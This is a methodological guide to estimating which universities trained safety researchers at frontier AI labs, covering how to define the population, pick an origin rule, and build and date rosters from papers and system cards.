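# How to estimate where frontier AI lab safety researchers were trained

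## Who counts as a lab safety researcher, and what counts as an academic origin

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety researchers, whose main work is making AI systems safe or testing their dangers. A researcher's academic origin is the university where that person trained and, if the information is available, the research group and adviser. Where these researchers trained matters to funders who want more people in the field, students choosing a doctoral programme, and critics who worry that the people judging the risks of AI come from too few departments.

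Estimates of where a lab's safety researchers trained are usually given as shares, such as a quarter from one university. Labs do not publish lists of their safety staff with degrees, so anyone who states such a share has compiled a roster of people they take to be safety staff and looked up where each one studied. Before compiling it, they had to decide who counts as a safety researcher and which university counts as the origin for someone who attended several. Either decision can change the share substantially, even when every record is correct.

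### The claims in circulation and the records behind them

Most published rankings cover a lab's whole workforce without separating out safety staff. Briefly's *New ranking*, a digest of a chart that circulated on X, puts Stanford well ahead of UC Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon among the universities that OpenAI's employees attended. The data came from workforce.ai, which tracks online professional profiles, and Briefly warns that this is "not a full picture" of the workforce.

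Mortensen (2024), writing on a software vendor's blog, gave numbers for much the same ranking, with 192 Stanford graduates (13.0% of OpenAI's employees), 167 from Berkeley (11.3%) and 107 from MIT (7.2%). Those percentages imply a total of about 1,480 people. But Mortensen's breakdown of the same company by job function lists 94 people in product management as 2.7%, which implies a total of about 3,500. Stanford's share of that larger total would be 5.5%. The smaller total may include only people whose profiles name a university. A share of that group is legitimate to report, but it is not the same as a share of all employees.

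Outsiders have little public data for checking such a figure against the company. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart that the news site The Information last updated in May 2026, lists 64 people at a company of around 3,000. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, a similar chart from July 2026, lists a little over 30 out of roughly 4,500. Both charts cover people with power, so they leave out almost everyone who does research without managing others. The total headcount is also uncertain. TrueUp, which tracks technology companies and their hiring, puts OpenAI at 7,000 employees, using data from workforce.ai. An undated entry in the company database PARAT lists about 171 "AI workers" at OpenAI, meaning anyone with a high probability of working with AI. Some of the gap between that count and the headcounts must come from the entry's age and some from its definition, but an outsider cannot tell how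 much comes from each.

The labs' hiring pages are public, but they list vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* and warned against reading them as a picture of current staff. A team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and one listing might lead to ten hires or none.

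That leaves four kinds of record, all of which people made for some other purpose:

- author lists on papers, together with the contributor lists in system cards (the reports that labs publish with a model, describing its tests and risks);
- team announcements and team pages, which place a named person in a particular group;
- public profiles, on LinkedIn or a personal website, which usually give both jobs and degrees;
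- dissertations and lists of graduates, which tie a person to a university, a year and often an adviser.

Papers and announcements are mainly useful for building the roster, and dissertations for establishing where someone trained. Profiles can help with both, but people write their own and update them when they choose.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published census of lab safety staff by university, though a few projects come close. *What holds AI safety together?* maps 200 AI safety papers by the author affiliations printed on them, so a researcher with a Berkeley doctorate who works at Anthropic appears under Anthropic. A public online atlas of people credited on AI companies' technical reports does sort researchers by school, but it has two entries for UC Berkeley, so a count taken from only one of them is too low. The shorter entry, *UC Berkeley (EECS)*, is named after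 the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences and lists two people, both at OpenAI. Josh Achiam has worked on AI safety, but Ilge Akkaya works on reinforcement learning and robotics and would not count as a safety researcher under any reasonable test.

### Which companies, which work

A study has to name the labs it covers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong on any list, while including xAI or Meta is a matter of judgement. Because Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, a study should also state whether safety staff elsewhere in Google count. A study that pools several labs into one share has good reason to report each lab separately as well, because the lab with the largest safety staff dominates the pooled figure. For example, a university that supplies half of a team of ten but almost nobody to a team of two hundred will look unimportant when the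 two are pooled.

It is harder to decide which kinds of work count as safety research. A narrow definition includes only alignment (trying to make models pursue the aims their developers intend) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model when it produces an answer). Broader definitions add safeguards (the filters and monitors that block misuse), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and policy work.

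One way to identify safety researchers is by their published work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collects the 80 papers relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them into nine approaches. A study could count as a safety researcher any lab employee who co-wrote a paper in one of the nine. Two people applying this rule would get nearly the same list, but it includes an engineer who helped with one experiment for a month and misses staff who never publish. According to the same review, some safety research stays unpublished for good reason, because the details would help people get around a defence.

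Job titles are a poor way to identify safety researchers because Anthropic and OpenAI give many of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. A study therefore has to rely on team pages and people's descriptions of their own work. It also needs a threshold for deciding whether safety is someone's main work, such as more than half of their time or membership of a named safety team.

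A broader definition of "safety researcher" would probably tend to lower the share who trained at the leading machine-learning departments. Alignment and interpretability teams recruit heavily from doctoral programmes in machine learning, and a fairly small number of universities run the large ones. Safeguards, security and policy teams also hire engineers, lawyers and people who have policed abuse at other internet companies. The effect on the share is only an expectation, but a study can easily test it by labelling each person on the roster by type of work and computing the share for both the narrow and broad groups. The choice of definition matters only if the two shares differ, in which case readers need to see both.

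### Heads or hours, one day or all time

Headcounts of the field often use full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two people working half time as one. FTEs are useful for measuring how much effort a lab puts into safety, but estimates of where researchers trained should normally count people, because a degree belongs to a person however many hours they work. If a team has three full-time and two half-time researchers, and only the half-timers trained at a given university, that university accounts for 2 of 5 people (40%) but only 1 of 4 FTEs (25%). When a study uses an FTE figure as its denominator, the true number of people is likely to be somewhat higher.

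A roster's date matters because safety staff move often. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff once focused on the safety of AGI (AI with the general abilities of a human) had left by August 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026. A roster from early 2024 would therefore be badly out of date in 2026.

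A study can count the people who hold safety posts on a chosen date, which gives the current composition of the staff, or everyone who has ever held one, which yields more names and shows where the labs have recruited over time. The all-time count gives a researcher who left in 2020 the same weight as one who works there now, and it can include people twice if they changed labs, as many have. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts how a group of senior researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic between December 2020 and February 2021, and describes a continuing drift of OpenAI's most safety-focused people to Anthropic, including Jan Leike.

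In an invented example, one lab's all-time list has 50 names and another's has 60. Ten people moved between the labs and appear on both lists, so there are 100 distinct people. One university trained 8 of the 10 who moved and 12 of the other 90, so its correct pooled share is 20 of 100, or 20%. Adding the lists together without matching names counts the movers twice and gives 28 of 110, or about 25%. This error inflates the shares of whichever universities trained the people who move most. Comparing the number of rows on the pooled list with the number of distinct people reveals it.

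Even when a roster is fixed to a single date, some people are between labs. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces noncompete clauses that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025), so a researcher may have stopped work at one lab without having started at the next. A workable rule is to assign these people to the last lab where they did safety work until they begin a new job, and to mark them so that readers can exclude them. Interns, contractors and visiting fellows also need a rule, because papers often list them alongside permanent staff. A roster that includes them by accident will overrepresent the universities where they are still enrolled.

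### Two headcounts, 85 and 373

Two public estimates, made about six months apart, give an idea of how much these choices matter.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. It estimates 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, 85 in total. It also estimates 5 in Meta's alignment and safety group, and does not list xAI. McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself. He looked at each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn presence, its output and who had worked on that output, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information" about its size. For the labs, he also used their published research agendas and included teams that work full-time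 on technical safety or interpretability.

One reader objected, putting Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 people or more. Another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small and asked what the criteria were. McAleese acknowledged that he could be underestimating companies that had grown so quickly, and that his approach misses what could be many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

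McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each revision, but this is weak evidence that his current estimates are too low. A third reader inferred from the rise that they were too low by 50 to 100%, which would raise the figure for the labs from 85 to between 128 and 170. Between the two versions, however, McAleese had added organisations and changed his model. The new model assumes that an organisation has always had its present size, which inflates the early years whether or not the 2025 estimate is right. Neither change is much evidence of whether 15 is the right number for OpenAI.

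In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader who works on technical safety at a university argued that McAleese's post counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses the many who do such work under another name. McAleese agreed. The same problem arises inside a lab, where a person may spend every day making a model harder to misuse but belong to a team with "product" or "security" in its name. McAleese also keeps a separate table for non-technical work, which lists 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic. Including these policy staff would raise the total for the three labs from 85 to 105, which still leaves out Anthropic's policy staff.

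The other estimate is far larger. It comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column of March 2026. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. She called her estimate rough. The digest also gives reported figures of about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. Mentat says that the counting method is undisclosed and "safety" is undefined, and points out that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

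If those last figures belong to the same count, they leave about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, about 2.4 times McAleese's 70. For OpenAI the ratio is 13. Hiring between the two estimates cannot explain a 13-fold difference, since TrueUp shows OpenAI's whole staff growing by 90% over a full year. More likely, the larger count included safeguards, trust-and-safety and policy staff at OpenAI whom McAleese left out on purpose. The two numbers are more useful as a low figure for a narrow definition and a high figure for a wide but unknown definition than as estimates of the population's true size.

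Suppose a study finds 20 safety researchers who trained at one university. They are 24% of a total of 85 people but 5% of a total of 373, so the choice of total alone changes the university's share more than fourfold.

Neither percentage is reliable, because the 20 names came from a roster with its own rule for whom to include. If they all came from alignment and interpretability teams, the wide count includes another 288 people among whom nobody looked for alumni. The share would stay at 24% only if about 68 of those 288 came from the same university, and it would fall to 5% only if none did. Dividing alumni found under a narrow rule by a wide headcount always pushes the share down, and the reverse pushes it up. An estimator can catch the mistake by checking whether the person who made the headcount would have included a few of the people in the numerator, and whether the search for alumni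 could have reached everyone in the headcount.

The denominator should be the number of people on the roster. Outside headcounts should serve only to estimate coverage, the share of the actual safety staff that the roster includes. A roster of 60 names covers about 71% of the staff if the true number is 85, but only 16% if it is 373. In the second case, readers should look closely at how those 60 people were selected.

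Investigators can settle most questions about who counts by writing a one-sentence definition before they collect any names. The definition could, for example, include everyone whom Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind employed on 1 December 2026 and who spent more than half their working time on alignment, interpretability, safeguards, red-teaming or evaluations, measured by headcount and excluding interns, contractors and policy staff. Writing it first matters because investigators who decide case by case will see where each borderline person studied and be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to include those who support the conclusion they expect.

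### Which university is the origin

Saying that a researcher "comes from Berkeley" can mean that they earned a bachelor's degree there, earned a doctorate there, or spent two years there as a postdoctoral researcher before a lab hired them.

Jonna Pihl earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Warsaw and a master's at Edinburgh, then began a doctorate at Toronto. Two years later, her adviser became a professor at New York University. Pihl moved with the group and finished her research there, but Toronto awarded the degree. She then did a postdoc at Berkeley and a one-year fellowship at Oxford, and a frontier lab hired her from Oxford to join its interpretability team.

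| Rule for origin | Pihl's origin | Question the rule suits |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | Warsaw | Where, and in which country, did the lab's researchers start out? |
| Doctorate | Toronto | Which universities award the research degrees that lead to these jobs? |
| Adviser's group | The adviser's group, at New York University when she finished | Which research groups and schools of thought feed the labs? |
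| Postdoctoral post | Berkeley | Where do people specialise after the doctorate? |
| Last university before the lab | Oxford | Where do the labs recruit? |
| Any university attended or worked at | All six | How many of the staff have some tie to a given university? |

Every row describes Pihl's career correctly. Problems arise when a study uses one rule and its readers assume another, or when the study applies whichever rule the available record supports. Pihl's profile might list all six universities, while her dissertation is in Toronto's repository and her doctoral papers give her affiliation as New York University from the third year on. Three assistants who each started from a different one of these sources would code her in three different ways.

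First degrees are practical to use because nearly everyone in a lab has one, and they suit questions about national origin, which is how the Global AI Talent Tracker uses them. But they are weak evidence of where a person learned to do research. The choice of degree level also affects comparisons between countries. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that India produces more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States does, but at doctoral level China is ahead of the United States and India is not. It also found that nearly half of those who complete AI-relevant doctorates in the United States are not US citizens. Many of them will have taken a first degree abroad, so a first-degree rule would credit universities in other countries with a large share of a lab's American-trained staff.

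The doctorate is the best default for deciding which university a lab's safety researchers "come from". Nearly everyone who has a doctorate has only one, most people learn to do research while earning it, and a dissertation can confirm where they earned it. For questions about ideas, the adviser's group is more informative. Two groups in one department may have nothing in common, and a single prolific adviser can account for most of a university's apparent lead. Tracing researchers to groups also takes the most work, since somebody has to find the adviser for every person on the roster.

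Treating the last university before the lab as a person's origin is the easiest rule to apply by accident, because anyone who relies on the affiliation on the person's last paper before the lab job is using it. The rule favours universities that host many short-term researchers, probably most of all those near the labs' offices. Counting postdoctoral posts has the same bias and also misses the many people who never held one.

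Counting any tie to a university produces the largest shares, and rankings based on online profiles may use this rule. If a roster of 85 researchers includes 12 with a Berkeley doctorate, 9 others who were postdoctoral researchers there and 6 more who took only a first degree there, Berkeley's share is 14% by doctorate and 32% by any tie. Under the wider rule, one person can count for several universities, so the universities' shares can add up to well over 100%. When the shares in a published table do so, its compilers have counted ties, and the figures are not comparable with those from a study that gave each person a single origin.

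### Unfinished, joint and missing degrees

Some people leave a doctorate after years of training to join a lab. A strict rule assigns them to the university that granted their last completed degree, while a looser one assigns them to the university where they did their doctoral research. The strict rule is easier to check, but it undercounts departments whose students the labs hire before they finish. Someone on leave from a doctorate may still finish it. The practical approach is to record the doctorate's status (completed, left, in progress) in a separate field and report how much counting unfinished doctorates changes the share.

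A researcher with a joint degree from two universities can be counted as half a person for each or as a whole person for both. Counting halves keeps the total at 100%. Counting whole people is easier to explain but slightly overstates both universities' shares. The choice makes little difference when only a few people on a roster of a hundred have joint degrees, as long as the study treats them all the same way.

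People without a doctorate pose a larger problem. The labs hire many researchers and engineers who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree, and a few who have no degree. Suppose that 50 of the 85 people on a roster hold doctorates, and 20 of those doctorates come from one university. The university then accounts for 40% of the doctorates but 24% of the staff, so a headline that gave 40% as its share of the staff would overstate that share by more than half. If the study wants one origin for everybody, it can use the highest completed degree, but this mixes four years of supervised research with an undergraduate course. In either case, the study should code people known to have no doctorate separately from the unknowns, the people whose training it failed to establish.

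Professors who work at a lab can also be miscounted. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, has also been an associate professor at Berkeley. Under a degree rule, that post doesn't affect her academic origin because it is a job. But a search for the university and lab names together will still return professors on leave and people with part-time appointments. Counting them inflates the share of researchers attributed to universities whose faculty take lab posts. The error is easy to spot because the university post overlaps with the lab job or starts many years after the person's last degree.

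A study needs to define what counts as a single university. For most purposes, each University of California campus is a separate university, but an Oxford college is part of Oxford. A roster that lists "Berkeley", "UC Berkeley" and "University of California" as three entries for the same university will understate its count. The study also needs a way to record training outside universities. MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do AI safety research under a mentor, has prepared people for careers in the field but awards no degree. A study of academic origin can leave such programmes out of its main figure, but recording them in a separate column takes little work and keeps coders from entering the fellowship as a university or substituting a university in its host city.

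These rules are easier to change if the study records each person's history before applying any of them, with one row for each period at an institution. Each row gives the dates, the role, the degree if there was one, the adviser if known, and the source. Pihl's history takes six rows. The choice between Warsaw and Toronto is then a filter, and a critic who prefers another rule can apply it to the same data without looking anyone up again.

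## Collecting names from papers and system cards

Most rosters start from author lists, because labs usually name the people who worked on the papers and system cards they publish. An estimator chooses the documents, copies the names, merges duplicates, removes people who did not work for the lab, separates safety work from other work, and records the date of each appearance. The last step is to decide how many appearances a person needs to be counted.

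The best-documented public example concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) listed the 223 people credited on at least one of five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and January 2025. They looked everyone up in OpenAlex, a free database that groups scholarly works into author profiles with affiliations, and found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201. Of those 201, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 had at some time had an American one.

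This study covers DeepSeek authors from across the company, including engineers, business staff and people who label training data, and doesn't identify which of them work on safety. Its percentages are also based on affiliations, so a job at an American firm counts the same as a degree from an American university. But a study of safety researchers has to go through the same steps, and Zegart and Johnston published enough detail for others to check theirs.

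The ten people who had a profile but no affiliation averaged 4.4 publications, compared with 61 for everyone with a profile, so the study lost mostly junior people. Zegart and Johnston judged that this did not significantly affect their overall findings, but there are enough missing authors to move a 55% share by about five points either way.

### Choosing the documents

Zegart and Johnston described the five papers they studied as all of DeepSeek's openly available research. In a June 2026 update (Hoover Institution, 2026), they added the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4, and called the seven "foundational". That description is safer because the seven leave out at least one DeepSeek paper, from January 2026, on a memory technique called Engram (The Star, *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release*, 2026).

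With two more papers, the list grew to 356 people, even though the authors had tightened their rule for inclusion. Only 271 of the 356 (76%) had a known affiliation, down from 90% a year earlier. A longer list is likely to include more people with little public information about them, so adding names can lower the proportion whose training can be established.

Papers about a company's main models credit the people who built them, but much of the safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appears in separate papers. A safety roster should therefore start from those separate papers, such as the 80 in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, and use model reports and system cards to find more names.

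Someone still has to decide which papers are safety papers. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by doctoral students at Columbia, covers 200 papers that the students chose by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, added others they found through X, two AI safety forums and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers, then checked the selection against four expert reading lists. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

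Several readers thought the selection was too narrow. One pointed out that the MATS research fellowship alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding papers from similar programmes might bring the total to between 400 and 500. Another suggested loosening the definition of a safety paper to see how much the results changed. The students agreed that this would be an important check, but said they had avoided keyword searches because the field is too fragmented for keywords to define it.

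The main danger of building a roster from a canon of papers is that it favours people who are already well known. A search that starts from prominent researchers tends to return their students and collaborators, which would raise the share of the universities where those researchers teach. A comparison with a wider set of safety papers can reveal this bias. If a university supplies 25% of the lab authors in the canon but 15% in the wider set, the choice of papers accounts for much of its lead.

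### Sampling from a conference

Some researchers draw a random sample from one large conference instead of choosing papers by hand. MacroPolo, a think tank, did this for several years with NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in machine learning. Its *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames from the 2018 conference and looked up the careers of 69 of them, chosen at random.

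For its first Global AI Talent Tracker, in 2020, MacroPolo sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and on personal and academic websites (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang used AI tools to handle a much larger sample than before, about 40% of the authors. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the sample size as 10,280 people. Ma and Yang found that 57% of the sample earned their first degree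 in China and 13% in the United States.

Unlike a hand-built roster, a random sample from the full public list of authors lets anyone calculate how far chance might have shifted the result, and lets a later team repeat the study. Drawing whole papers makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, because co-authors often trained together.

Conference authors are the wrong population for estimating where a lab's staff were trained, let alone its safety researchers. The sample includes lab employees only if they publish at that conference, and it mixes them with thousands of academics. In the 2019 data, 27% of authors working at American institutions had a first degree from China, and Ma and Yang found that the equivalent share rose by four points between 2022 and 2025. When The Economist analysed the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, only 15% had any degree from a Chinese university,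 according to 凤凰网. The years and rules differ, but the GPT-5 figure was lower even though it counted any Chinese degree, not just first degrees.

Two teams can also get different answers from the same conference. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 random papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 51% had started out in China, six points below the Carnegie figure. Chance should rarely produce a gap that wide between samples of this size. Some of it probably comes from how the two teams coded people's education or treated those whose first degree they could not find. A safety study that uses AI tools to code education can measure this kind of error by having a person independently look up 100 random names.

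A website under the name *The Global AI Talent Tracker* advertises a "Version 3.0" of the series, and nobody should use it as a substitute. It is unclear who runs it, and its figures contradict each other:

- The heading promises data from NeurIPS 2025, but the findings describe authors at NeurIPS 2024.
- The method section describes identifying every author of 9,087 papers at three conferences, yet the total is 4,622 people, about one for every two papers.
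- The site puts the share of China-educated researchers who work in China at 11%, while Ma and Yang found 69%.

The site also says that 59% of elite researchers work at American institutions. In the 2019 tracker, 59% of all authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones, so whoever built the site may have reused old numbers under new labels. The site also leaves out purely industry authors where possible, so it would be useless for studying labs even if its numbers were sound.

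### Copying out the names

A paper's author list can differ between versions. For DeepSeek's R1 paper, Zegart and Johnston found five names only in the arXiv record and four only in the PDF, and they kept all nine.

The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists all five of the extra names in R1's arXiv record with a star, which DeepSeek uses to mark people who have left the team. The same two names also appear twice in both the V3 list and the arXiv record. Whoever filled in the record may have worked from the older list, in which case the five people had no part in R1. This doesn't explain why Wanjia Zhao, who also has a star in the V3 list, is in R1's PDF but missing from the arXiv record. A careful study would keep such names, mark which version each came from, and treat the PDF as the better evidence.

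Adding up the counts catches many copying errors. The R1 PDF has 195 entries with one repeat, so it names 194 people. The arXiv record has 197 entries with two repeats, so it names 195. Adding the five names missing from the PDF or the four missing from the arXiv record gives 199, but Zegart and Johnston's table gives 200 and the note beneath it 201. Their overall total is 223, but they report 31 people on all five papers, 50 on four, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one, which adds up to 222. They also report that 11 people had no OpenAlex profile, and subtracting those from 222 gives the 211 they analysed.

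Miscounting one person is harmless in a list of 223, but a roster for one lab's safety team may have only 15 to 40 names, so each person accounts for about 2.5 to 7 percentage points.

Repeats within a list are easy to find because the spelling is the same. DeepSeek's came from people who held two roles, such as Shengfeng Ye, whom the V3 report credits under both engineering and business. Repeats between papers are harder to find. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists an "H. Zhang". *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists no H. Zhang but does list a Han Zhang and a Haoling Zhang, and neither of those full names appears in the earlier list. H. Zhang could be either of them or someone else who left. A program that matches exact spellings would treat all three as different people.

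If variants of a person's name aren't merged, the roster becomes too long and that person seems less active. Someone who signed one paper with an initial and another with a full first name becomes two people with one paper each. If the study requires two papers, it then drops both entries. This is most likely with names that authors often shorten or transliterate in several ways, so the study may undercount some countries' universities more than others. The remedy is to sort the list by surname and initial, read through it, and check close matches against co-authors and topics. The opposite mistake, merging two people who share a name, is a bigger risk when the search moves on to author profiles.

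### Telling staff from outsiders

DeepSeek's model reports list its own team, but safety papers often list academics, independent researchers and students alongside lab employees. Symbols beside the names show each author's stated affiliation, and footnotes may qualify it. An author listed under the lab is not permanent staff if a footnote mentions an internship. A footnote saying that a university-affiliated author did the work at the lab probably means the author was visiting or has since left.

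The estimator should first write down which affiliations count as the lab. Authors at Google may print "Google", "Google Research" or "Google DeepMind", and "Google" alone does not identify a team. MacroPolo classified multinational companies by headquarters, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. That rule suits comparisons between countries but is too broad for a roster of one lab.

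Some people list two affiliations, usually a company and a university. Sheehan and Zhuang used whichever one the person published new research under. If someone published under both, Sheehan and Zhuang checked that person's website to decide which was the main one. The same rule works for professors with part-time posts at a lab, as long as the analyst applies it to everyone and records the second affiliation.

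Research fellowships cause errors that can't be detected from affiliations alone. In the discussion of *What holds AI safety together?*, a reader argued that nonprofit fellowships produce a large amount of safety research with mentors from other institutions, and that this might explain why universities look so central in the network. The students accepted that the result could be an artefact. They wrote that fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation, which credits a university with work done in a setting close to industry. They promised to check how common this was.

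The objection is serious for the network, whose links depend on printed affiliations. A roster of lab staff is less affected when fellows list a university, because they are not employees and this step correctly leaves them out. The roster is more affected when a mentor who works at a lab signs with a university affiliation and is wrongly left out, or when a fellow signs with the lab's name and is wrongly included. Comparing the roster with the fellowships' own lists of fellows and mentors reveals both errors. MATS and several similar programmes keep public lists of their papers, which makes the comparison quick.

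Fewer than 10% of authors in the network had more than one affiliation across the 200 papers. Most of them had moved in mid-career, and a minority were students who joined a lab after their first papers. This group is small enough for a study to start by checking everyone in it by hand. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers in the network but collaborated relatively little with other institutions. Outsiders are therefore likely to be a smaller problem on papers that a lab leads than on papers to which it contributed one or two authors.

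### Finding the safety researchers on a lab-wide list

After these steps, the list contains lab employees, but many of them may not work on safety. Contribution statements are the best evidence of who does. Many papers end with a paragraph describing who designed the experiments, who wrote the code and who supervised, and some large reports group the names under headings.

Contributor headings are useful only if they stay the same across papers, and DeepSeek changed its headings. Its V2 and V3 papers group people by function. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 148 were in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, with two people in more than one group. The R1 paper, published a month later, groups people by rank, with 18 core contributors and 176 others. Zegart and Johnston could not apply one definition of "researcher" across all five papers, so their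 223 people include everyone listed. About a quarter of the people on the V3 paper worked outside research and engineering.

Who counts as an author can vary between papers from the same lab. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people from its business, compliance, annotation and design teams without listing them as authors, but 40 of them were listed as authors on later papers. A list of authors compiled from the first paper alone would have left out those 40, although their jobs may not have changed.

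None of DeepSeek's headings identifies safety work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 12,000 questions for judging whether the model's answers are harmless, but the labels "core contributor" and "contributor" don't show who built the set. Labels are also easy to copy wrongly. Zegart and Johnston's text names Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao among R1's core contributors, but their table of leading researchers marks none of the three as core. A study should therefore store each label exactly as the paper prints it, next to the paper's title, and do any regrouping in a separate column.

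System cards are especially tempting because their subject is safety. But a card reports on a whole model, and its list of names can cover everyone who built that model. Zegart and Johnston used one such list, the 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1, as a comparison for DeepSeek:

| Group | People | Mean citations | Median citations | Median number of works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
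| All DeepSeek authors with a profile | 211 | 1,059 | 249 | 24 |
| DeepSeek authors on all five papers | 31 | 1,554 | 501 | 51 |
| Authors of the o1 system card | 265 | 4,403 | 338 | 16 |

They concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited than their counterparts at OpenAI. The comparison is uneven because it sets 31 people selected for appearing on every paper against an unselected list from a single document. Across the two full lists, the typical OpenAI author has more citations but fewer works than the typical DeepSeek author.

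OpenAI's mean citation count is 13 times its median, which implies that the list combines a few very highly cited researchers with a majority who have modest publication records. A lab-wide list mixes very different jobs and careers, so a share computed from the whole list describes that mixture rather than safety researchers specifically.

Safety researchers may be a small share of the people named on a system card. Stephen McAleese's narrow estimate put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15. If all of them were on the o1 system card, they would make up less than 6% of its 265 names. Suppose instead that 30 of the 265 work on safety, and that one university trained 9 of those 30 (30%) and 19 of the other 235 (8%). Its share of the full list would be 28 of 265, or 11%, which is much closer to its share of the other staff than to its share of safety researchers. The error can go in either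 direction, depending on whether the university trained a larger or smaller share of the other staff than of the safety researchers.

If a system card groups its contributors by team, the names under the safety headings can go straight onto the roster. Otherwise, every name is only a candidate until a safety paper, a team page or the person's own description confirms that they work on safety.

### Dating each appearance

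An author list names the people who worked on a project, some of whom may have left before publication. DeepSeek, unusually, marks those who have left with a star. Chong Ruan has no star in the V3 list of December 2024 but has one in the V3.2 list a year later, so Ruan left between the two. Daya Guo and Bingxuan Wang have no star in the V3.2 list but have one in the V4 list of 2026. All three were among the 31 people on all five of the original papers.

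Conclusions from such lists quickly go out of date. In January 2026 The Star reported that, based on an updated version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek appeared to have kept all 18 of its core scientists. Guo was one of the 18, and the V4 paper appeared within months.

A star is stronger evidence that someone has left than a missing star is that they have stayed. According to *Core Chinese research team behind cutting-edge AI model R1 remains intact* (2026), an unsigned repost of a news report, the number of stars on the R1 paper went from six to ten to five over three versions. If stars marked everyone who had ever left, the number could fall only if people returned or the company dropped names from the list. The repost is a poor source, but anyone can check its counts against the three versions.

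The June 2026 update also has a problem with departures. Its summary on the Hoover Institution site gives the number of people on all seven papers as 31, the same as the number on the first five. That would be possible only if everyone on the first five papers was also on the last two. But Fuli Luo, one of the original 31, had left by the V3 paper and is not among the researchers and engineers on the V3.2 or V4 papers. The update also gives last year's median citation count for the group as roughly 700, while the 2025 study gave 501. The update must have changed the rule or corrected some names, and the two groups of 31 cannot be the same people. The contradiction is visible only because the first study printed its 31 names, which is a good reason to keep dated copies of any roster.

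If a lab does not mark departures, the estimator can record the first and last dates each person appears under the lab's name, and count that person as current staff for a limited time after the last date. A year is a reasonable limit given how often safety staff move. After that, the person stays on the current roster only if another record confirms the job. Without a limit, former staff accumulate on the roster, and the estimated shares shift towards the universities where the labs' early hires trained.

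### How many papers to require

One paper with a lab affiliation is weak evidence that someone works mainly on safety, so a common remedy is to require two.

Requiring people to appear on at least two papers would exclude only 22 DeepSeek authors, about 10%, because each model report credits a large part of the company. Safety papers have shorter author lists and each covers one project, so many real safety researchers will appear on only one.

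In an invented example, a search of a lab's safety papers finds 120 names, but only 80 belong to safety researchers. One university trained 20 of those 80, so its share of the safety researchers is 25%.

| | At least one paper | At least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers on the roster | 80 | 50 |
| Other people on the roster | 40 | 8 |
| People on the roster trained at the university | 24 | 16 |
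| University's share | 20% | 28% |

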